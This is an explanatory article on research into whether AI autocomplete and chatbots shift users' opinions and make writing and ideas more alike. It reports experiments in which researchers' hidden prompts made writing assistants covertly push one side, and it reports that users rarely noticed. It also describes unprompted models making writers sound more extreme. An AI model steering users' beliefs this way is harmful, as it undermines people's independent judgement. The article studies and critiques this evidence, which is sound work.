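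It would be easy to extend the experiment with mugs and cups. According to Suffill and colleagues, native speakers tend to prefer "mug" for a large vessel with a flat bottom. If category adjustment applies here, people whose chatbot called a vessel a "cup" should later remember it as slightly smaller than people whose chatbot called it a "mug". After the puzzles, participants could look at a row of vessels of different sizes and silently point to the one they had seen. The same test should find no difference for "couch" and "sofa", which bring to mind much the same piece of furniture.

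## Do AI writing suggestions change what people believe?

Writing assistants that complete people's sentences can supply opinions as well as words, and experiments show that people's opinions then shift. In a study published in March 2026, people who wrote an essay with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. An article in Scientific American was headlined "AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write. It changes how you think." The assistant's suggestions contained arguments, so the result is evidence of persuasion but doesn't show that vocabulary alone changes thought.

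### An assistant with opinions

This line of research began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people in the United States were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others used an editor that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept the suggestion word by word.

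The suggestions came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The software added a hidden instruction to explain why social media was good for society or, for another group, why it was bad. The model still tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it was good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction, and both shifts were about 0.2 standard deviations. Most people with an assistant still did much of the writing themselves, and on average they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

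The researchers did not ask for people's opinions before the experiment. They asked afterwards what people had thought before writing, but even those answers leaned slightly towards the assistant's view. The experiment also had no group that read the model's arguments without using the assistant, so the arguments alone might have changed people's minds.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) filled both gaps with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing.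 A third read a list of the model's arguments before writing but had no autocomplete. The survey afterwards included unrelated questions to hide its purpose.

On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), the autocomplete group's average answer was almost half a point closer to the assistant's view than the unaided group's. Half the people moving one step, for example from 3 ("not sure") to 4, would produce a half-point gap.

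In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, took a liberal position on some topics and a conservative one on others. If someone writing about the death penalty began "In my view", it might add that the practice should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who used the assistant shifted towards its position, while those of the control group did not.

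Few people noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. This makes it less likely that people simply deferred to the assistant as an expert, since learning about the bias should then have reduced their trust in it.

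Warnings did not reliably change how writers responded to ordinary AI text either. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) told some writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers edited the AI's text, and preferred it to their own, about as often as writers who were not warned.

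### Reading arguments and writing with them

Reading the same arguments in a list had a weaker effect on people's views than autocomplete did, which suggests that people did not change their minds only because they learned new arguments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people putting biased views into their own writing. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of their paper, claims only that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence.

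The cautious version is safer because the two groups differed in other ways. One group saw the list before they started writing, while the other received suggestions as they wrote, so the suggestions were fresher in their minds at the survey. The suggestions also appeared at the cursor, just when people were looking for something to say, and continued the sentence they had begun. Researchers could isolate the effect of writing by pairing each writer with a reader who watches the essay appear on a screen, with the same suggestions at the same moments, but doesn't write anything.

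About 30% of the autocomplete group in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too. This subgroup probably included a disproportionate number of people who already opposed testing, since Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. That imbalance should have made the shift harder to detect, so it is unlikely to be the explanation. The result seems to count against writing as the cause, unless people can take an idea from a suggestion without accepting its words.

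### How suggestions displace a writer's own ideas

Interviews with writers provide some evidence that AI suggestions can change what people believe. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, each person watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking at each point.

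Writers normally begin by searching their memory for something to say. The suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before writers had finished searching. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, and agreeing with it was much easier than finding that it matched what they had wanted to say. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

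After accepting a suggested sentence, people often adopted it as their own. One person accepted a general claim that social media connects people, then added a personal experience to explain why it was true. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about. Most felt fully in control because they could delete anything they disliked. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing", in which evaluating suggestions partly replaces coming up with ideas.

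The interviewers asked people what a suggestion had made them think, which invites them to describe an influence. The team therefore also analysed 1,291 writing sessions, reused from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, as we would expect if they spent much of the saved time reading suggestions.

The researchers then sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness or staying in touch with friends. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that it appeared in the essay by 3.97. When they counted only the text people typed themselves, the factor was 1.65. If 20% of people would write about loneliness without any suggestion on it, multiplying their odds by 3.97 would raise that share to about 50%, and multiplying by 1.65 would raise it to about 29%.

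These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because the model continued whatever the writer had begun. Someone who started a sentence about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between assistants is stronger evidence, because people were randomly assigned to them. Addiction and distraction were the topic of 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions, and its users wrote more about that topic than unaided writers did.

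### Persuading yourself

People who add their own reasons to a suggested claim may be persuading themselves. Psychologists define self-persuasion as a change of mind that comes from producing arguments rather than receiving them. *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, gives three reasons why self-persuasion may work better than direct persuasion. People check their own ideas less critically than other people's, they don't feel pushed, and they choose the reasons they find most convincing.

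In a field experiment reported in *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing* (Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues, 2020), people followed a rule more often whether the researchers gave them arguments for it or asked them to think of some. But only those who came up with the arguments themselves rated the rule as more important than a control group did.

Writing an essay can also shift opinions without AI supplying the ideas. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Those who wrote an essay against their own view ended up with different attitudes from those who wrote a neutral essay. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. It predicts a larger change when people feel free to refuse the task, because they can't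 blame someone else for what they wrote, but stressing that they had a choice made no significant difference.

Sterling Williams-Ceci mentioned three explanations to Dolan for autocomplete's effect on opinions. One is dissonance. Another is that people infer their opinion from what they have just written. The third is that people recall arguments for one side more easily when they take the survey. The multi-laboratory result weakens the dissonance explanation, at least in its traditional form. The recall explanation works particularly well for people who accepted no suggestions, since someone can reject a suggestion and still remember its argument a few minutes later.

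If easier recall is the cause, asking people to list arguments for the other side just before the survey should reduce the shift. A general warning that the assistant is biased doesn't remind people of those arguments, which may be why warnings failed.

### Persuasion by content, influence by vocabulary

None of these explanations depends on the assistant's exact wording, so they describe ordinary persuasion rather than a Whorfian effect. The suggestion about the death penalty, for example, contained a position and a constitutional reason for it. A writer would get the same reason from a paraphrase, such as "The Constitution bans cruel punishments, and execution is one of them", or from a Spanish translation.

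Reactive writing comes closer to a change in how people think, because writers spend less time searching their own memory. But the cause seems to be when and where the suggestions appear. Bhat and colleagues propose using a sidebar for suggestions that might change a writer's direction, so that writers can consult them when they choose. If writers then went back to searching for their own ideas, the same words would have had a different effect because of where they appeared.

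Research on chatbots that argue openly also suggests that content drives persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in conversations about British policy. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group shifted opinion.

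The limit also cut the number of words, so it doesn't isolate the effect of claims. But when the researchers analysed both together, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. They also counted hedges such as "perhaps", boosters such as "clearly" and maximisers such as "completely", and none of these explained the AI's advantage over people. Other features of wording could still affect persuasion, including any that the AI and human persuaders shared.

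Röttger and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of wording, because they compared two versions of the same person's opinion. Writers wrote one paragraph themselves, and a model wrote another from their paragraph, their notes or just a rating of how strongly they agreed. The writers could then edit the model's version. Among 7,996 new readers, the AI versions shifted opinions by 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, with no reliable advantage where it had changed this only a little.

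The content differed too, though. In the main study, readers rated the AI versions 23 points more informative, and a model that received only a rating had to supply all the arguments itself. An experiment on wording would have to keep the position and the arguments the same. For example, four assistants could make these suggestions in an essay on testing:

| Position | "Test" wording | "Assessment" wording |
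|---|---|---|
| In favour | Standardised tests help parents compare schools. | Standardised assessments help parents compare schools. |
| Against | Preparing for tests takes time from art and music. | Preparing for assessments takes time from art and music. |

Each writer would use one assistant, chosen at random, and independent judges would check that the paired sentences made the same claim. The difference between rows would show the effect of the arguments, and the difference between columns the effect of the words. The survey would have to avoid both terms, perhaps by asking whether every 14-year-old in the country should sit the same maths paper.

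Such an experiment would need about 400 people in each of the two groups it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the size that Jakesch and colleagues found for position. If wording had a quarter of that effect, it would need about 6,300 in each group. The experiment would also measure only opinions, not perception or memory.

### How long the shift lasts

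The autocomplete experiments measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted until the next day. The closest evidence comes from people who discussed politics with a persuasive chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, or about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

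If a half-point shift from autocomplete faded at the same rate, about 0.2 points would remain after a month and 0.07 after most of a year. The shift might fade more slowly, because people tend to keep opinions longer when they have thought them through, and some writers supplied reasons of their own. It might fade faster, since many writers only skimmed a suggestion and checked that they didn't disagree. Repeated use could renew the effect, but only if the suggestions kept favouring the same side and people kept writing about the same issue.

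Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". Even a temporary shift could matter in the last days of a close campaign. But the experiments measured opinions on policies, not votes, and the researchers had told the assistants which side to take. Ordinary assistants can also change the opinions a text expresses. Röttger and colleagues did not tell their models to favour a side, yet readers judged the writers' views to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. The writers left 77% of the models' paragraphs unedited, although most said they did not want AI to make their views look more extreme.

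## If AI makes writing more alike, does it make thinking more alike?

There is good evidence that AI tools make texts more alike, but much less that they make their users think more alike, because nearly every study has measured work that a model helped to produce. In one of the few tests of people working without the tool afterwards, students who had used ChatGPT for five days went back to roughly their old level of creativity. Their ideas stayed slightly more similar to one another, though the evidence for that is shaky. Researchers use "homogenisation" to mean a fall in the variety of texts, ideas or ways of reasoning across a group, so it is easy to mistake evidence that texts have become more alike for evidence that thinking has.

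### From common patterns to common thoughts

The fullest argument that AI narrows thought comes from Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in Trends in Cognitive Sciences. Models learn to predict likely text, so they favour common patterns over rare ones. Their training texts overrepresent wealthy, English-speaking countries, and developers tune the models towards answers that human raters prefer, which reduces variety further. Hundreds of millions of people take suggestions from the same few models. The resulting text goes online, new models learn from it, and the cycle repeats. The article predicts that language, perspectives and reasoning will narrow as a result.

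Some steps in this argument rest on data and others are forecasts.

| Claim | Main evidence in the article | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models' answers vary less than people's | GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires about values 1,000 times, with much less variation than people from different cultures | Data on models |
| People who use a model produce more similar work | Experiments on rewriting texts and generating ideas | Data on assisted work |
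| Users adopt the model's views | Experiments with opinionated writing assistants | Data from just after writing |
| Users come to reason in the same way | Models' own reasoning habits, and brain activity during assisted writing | Forecast |
| Groups become worse at solving problems | Varied groups can outperform groups of the ablest individuals | Forecast |
| New models learn from the more uniform text and narrow it further | Models trained on machine-written text produce less varied text | Data on models, forecast for people |

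The claim about reasoning has the least support. In one experiment the article cites, GPT-4o had to learn which vehicles belonged in which group. It took four times as long when it reasoned step by step, because it kept applying a rule that had exceptions. The experiment gives no evidence that users copy this weakness. Another study found that people who wrote with a model had weaker coordination between brain regions and remembered the text less well. But giving an essay little attention doesn't necessarily make people think more alike.

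Sourati and colleagues mostly write about risks, and they list the long-term effects on users as an open question because nobody has yet tracked people's memory and reasoning over time. But they state the effect as fact in one caption, which Sourati repeated almost word for word to USC Dornsife: when the same models mediate people's differences, those differences become homogenised, "producing standardized expressions and thoughts across users".

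### What 880,000 texts show

Sourati also led the largest study of whether writing has become more uniform, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. The researchers analysed more than 880,000 texts. To study what changed after ChatGPT's release, they used about 778,000 of these, made up of stories from Reddit, local news articles from the American site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers. They used the rest in experiments on rewriting.

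The researchers gave each text five scores: the chance that two words picked at random are the same, the unpredictability of the vocabulary, the share of distinct words, the number of words that appear only once, and the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance, or spread, of each score month by month. Four of the scores describe vocabulary, one describes sentence structure, and none describes ideas.

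| Texts | Change at ChatGPT's release | Change in trend afterwards | Did AI use predict later variance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories (318,490) | None detected (p = 0.10) | Downward (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Patch news (379,583) | Sharp fall (p < 0.001) | Downward (p = 0.049) | Not reliably (p = 0.11) |
| Computer science abstracts (80,238) | None detected (p = 0.70) | Downward (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.036) |

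Variety declined in all three places, but how much of the decline ChatGPT caused is less clear. Abstracts were already becoming more uniform before its release. Patch shows the sharpest immediate fall, but hardly anyone had used ChatGPT by then, so a change at the site itself seems a likelier cause. For Reddit, the test of whether AI use predicts later variance used the previous 20 months of both series. That meant fitting 41 coefficients to 62 months of data, which makes the result fragile.

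The decline could also have happened without any change in how people write on their own. Suppose people write exactly as before, but a fifth of the stories now come from a model, with the same average score as human stories and half the variance. The overall variance would fall by 10% (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9).

To test the effect of AI directly, the researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them, with neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". They report that this reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%. Variance is based on squared distances from the average, so the typical distance itself fell by about 11% to 29%. Of the 12 comparisons they highlight, ten showed a reliable fall, one showed a fall that could have been chance, and one showed a rise, when Llama corrected the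 grammar of the abstracts. These percentages apply to texts rewritten by a model and don't measure how much writing on Reddit has narrowed since 2022.

According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), models are making styles more similar "without changing the overall meaning". The finding about meaning also comes from the rewriting experiment. The researchers compared each original with its rewritten version using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95 out of 1. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of texts and judged nearly all of them very similar. Nobody measured whether the meaning of Reddit stories in general had changed between 2018 and 2024.

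Sourati and colleagues connect style with thought by appealing to "the inextricable connection between language and thought". They suggest that less varied language could, at an extreme, "narrow the range of thought", a phrase from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They offer this as a possibility, and research on linguistic relativity gives it little support. Orwell's government removes words from the language, whereas a model that polishes a story removes them only from that story, and the author still knows them. Words affect thought most when they mark a distinction that a person would otherwise miss. The five scores measure how varied a writer's words are, but not which distinctions the writer makes.

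### Similar stories and favourite foods

AI help also makes people's ideas more alike, and ideas are closer to thought than sentence length or vocabulary are. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which AI-generated story ideas raised the rated creativity of individual stories but made the stories more alike. In other experiments, people who listed ideas with ChatGPT came up with more of them, in more detail, but the ideas were more alike from person to person.

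Both results make sense if a model gives many people the same fairly good idea. It helps a writer who would have had a weaker idea, but that idea might have been unusual, and the group loses it. The writers may still be able to invent different plots, and researchers could test this by asking them to write a second story without help.

AI can reduce the range of ideas a group considers without changing how any of its members think. If ten members of a committee each ask a chatbot for a plan and all get the same one, the committee will consider fewer plans, even though each member might have thought of something else. This is the strongest part of the argument about collective problem-solving.

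In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-4o autocomplete that suggested up to ten words at a time and wasn't instructed to favour American culture. Its most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for favourite food, and Christmas for favourite festival. The suggestions adapted once a writer had mentioned something Indian, so they probably had the most influence on people who hadn't yet decided what to write.

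About 53% of the text in the Indians' essays came from the model, compared with 42% in the Americans'. With suggestions, the Indians wrote more like Americans, both in what they mentioned and in how they described it. They tended to present Indian food and festivals as an outsider might. Essays also became more alike within each country.

The statistics make the similarity results look more certain than they are. For example, to compare Indians and Americans who wrote without AI, Agarwal and colleagues measured how similar each essay was to every other essay on the same topic from the same country. This gave 2,728 similarity scores from only 53 people, and their test treated the scores as independent even though one person with an unusual style affects dozens of them.

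The paper opens with a cartoon of a man about to name the Bollywood actor Shah Rukh Khan as his favourite celebrity. Autocomplete suggests Sylvester Stallone, and he thinks, "I'll just accept this." His essay has become more American, but he evidently still prefers Khan. To find out whether real participants' preferences had changed, the researchers would have had to ask about them again later, without autocomplete.

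The researchers may already have data for a related test. After the writing tasks, participants completed a short questionnaire on values such as tradition and power, which confirmed that Indians and Americans differed on eight of the ten values. If the suggestions had made Indians think more like Americans, the 36 Indians who received them should have given answers closer to the Americans' than the 24 who wrote without them did. With so few people, this comparison could reliably detect only a large shift, about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more.

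### The text changes but the author doesn't

When a tool has written part of a text, similarity between texts reflects both what people think and what the tool tends to write. The study of 880,000 texts shows how much a tool can change the writing when the author's thinking has not changed. The researchers trained classifiers to guess an author's traits from their writing, then applied them to rewritten versions of the same texts. The classifiers' average score fell by about six percentage points. For speeches in the US Congress, where they guessed the speaker's party, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.59, while random guessing would score 0.49. After rewriting, the classifiers also labelled more Republicans as Democrats.

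The collection of speeches begins in the 1870s and ends before ChatGPT existed. Rephrasing the speeches with GPT-3.5 made their language more alike but did not change the speakers' politics.

Writers can correct what a model writes for them, but they often don't. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 British adults edited only 23% of the AI's versions of their political opinions, and most edits were tiny. Readers then formed more uniform impressions of the writers than they did from the writers' own paragraphs on 22 of 29 measures, including perceived confidence. The spread of perceived confidence fell by about 15%, mainly because the AI made hesitant writers sound more confident. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed among the least confident gained 18 points on a 100-point scale, while those who already seemed confident gained about three.

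Readers also thought writers were more educated and better paid when AI had helped them write. A few minutes with a chatbot can't change a person's education or income, so these impressions must have come from the text. The text could also explain why readers perceived more extreme opinions, although the writers' opinions could have shifted as they read the AI's version.

The AI-edited paragraph may be closer to what the person thinks than the one they wrote. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph 63% of the time, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Someone who struggles to write may well recognise a good statement of their view when they see one. But people may also prefer the AI's paragraph because it is clearer and then decide that it must be what they meant. A researcher who has only the finished paragraph can't tell which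 happened.

These results also raise doubts about the claim that rewriting preserves meaning. Readers' ratings moved by an average of six points even when the AI only had to improve the writer's full paragraph. "I doubt this will work" and "This will not work" are about the same subject and would probably score as similar, but the second is much more certain. Heavier use may change content as well as tone. *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds* quotes an NBC News report on an experiment in which people who relied heavily on a model gave answers that differed in meaning from everyone else's.

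Uniform texts could still affect how people think indirectly. If models make most online opinions sound confident and similar, readers may overestimate how many people agree and move towards the apparent majority. That would be ordinary social influence, and it could affect people who never use AI.

### When the tool is gone

To find out whether a tool has changed its users, researchers have to test them without it. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues did this with 61 students at a Chinese university. Every day for a week, the students listed creative uses for a common object, such as a pen, and worked on a product-design problem. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days, and a randomly chosen half used ChatGPT on the five days in between. A month later, all the students listed uses for a sponge without help.

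ChatGPT raised the students' scores, but the gain did not last. On the final day with the tool, the ChatGPT group scored 40 for novelty and the other students scored 15. The next day, without it, the scores were 18 and 13, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The students' ideas remained more similar. The table shows the average similarity in meaning between the uses they listed, with higher numbers for more similar ideas.

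| Day | Group that never used ChatGPT | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, everyone unaided | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2 to 6, ChatGPT available to one group | 0.30 to 0.48 | 0.45 to 0.59 |
| 7, everyone unaided | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30, everyone unaided | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had a lasting effect on the diversity of ideas. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI use makes people's own ideas more alike, but it is weak. The gap between the groups on day 30 was 0.06, while changing the object alone moved the other group's score by up to 0.18 from one day to another. If the effect were a lasting habit, the gap should have shrunk or held steady, but it was twice as large after a month as on the day after the students lost the tool. The groups were also equal on day 7 in how widely their ideas spread out on a map of meanings, and differed on this measure only on day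 30.

The p-value for day 30 is 0.001 or less, but the paper doesn't explain how the test accounted for each idea appearing in many comparisons. Thirty people with five ideas each produce 11,175 pairs of ideas, and those pairs are far from independent. The final test was a follow-up survey rather than a laboratory session, and some students may have kept using ChatGPT during the month.

If the effect is real, it might not be a change in how the students think. They had seen ChatGPT's answers to five similar problems and may have remembered the kinds of use it suggested, as they might after reading a book of craft ideas. A month later, their answers still shared longer strings of identical characters than the other group's did, so they may also have picked up its phrasing.

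A better test would involve no writing. Sourati and colleagues mention in their opinion article that Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals by relationships such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. Researchers could give a random half of a large, varied group a chatbot for several months, then ask everyone to sort pictures of animals without it. If the chatbot users sorted the pictures in fewer ways than the others, their thinking would have become more alike in at least one respect, and copying the model's prose couldn't explain the result.

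### Is AI making people "more robotic"?

A more dramatic version of the claim spread in August 2026. *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* (Tangermann, 2026) covered a paper by Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues in *AI & Society*. The researchers coined the term "robotoid humanness" for the idea that customers who often deal with service robots learn to adapt to the machine's pace and logic, and eventually see themselves in its terms.

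The paper contains no data on people. ScienceAlert called it "entirely theoretical", and Tangermann also noted, well below the headline, that nobody had tested the framework. The University of Birmingham's press release, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, was more misleading. The university wrote that the research "has found" that humanlike robots can reshape or destabilise how consumers see themselves, but then described only a framework.

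The idea has some basis, since people adapt their words to computers, especially when they think the computer is basic. But a customer who says "refund, order 4471" to a machine may be chatty with the next human assistant, much as people speak simply to a tourist and then normally to their friends. To support the claim, researchers would need to record how customers talk to people before and after months of dealing with machines, and compare them with customers who had dealt only with human staff.
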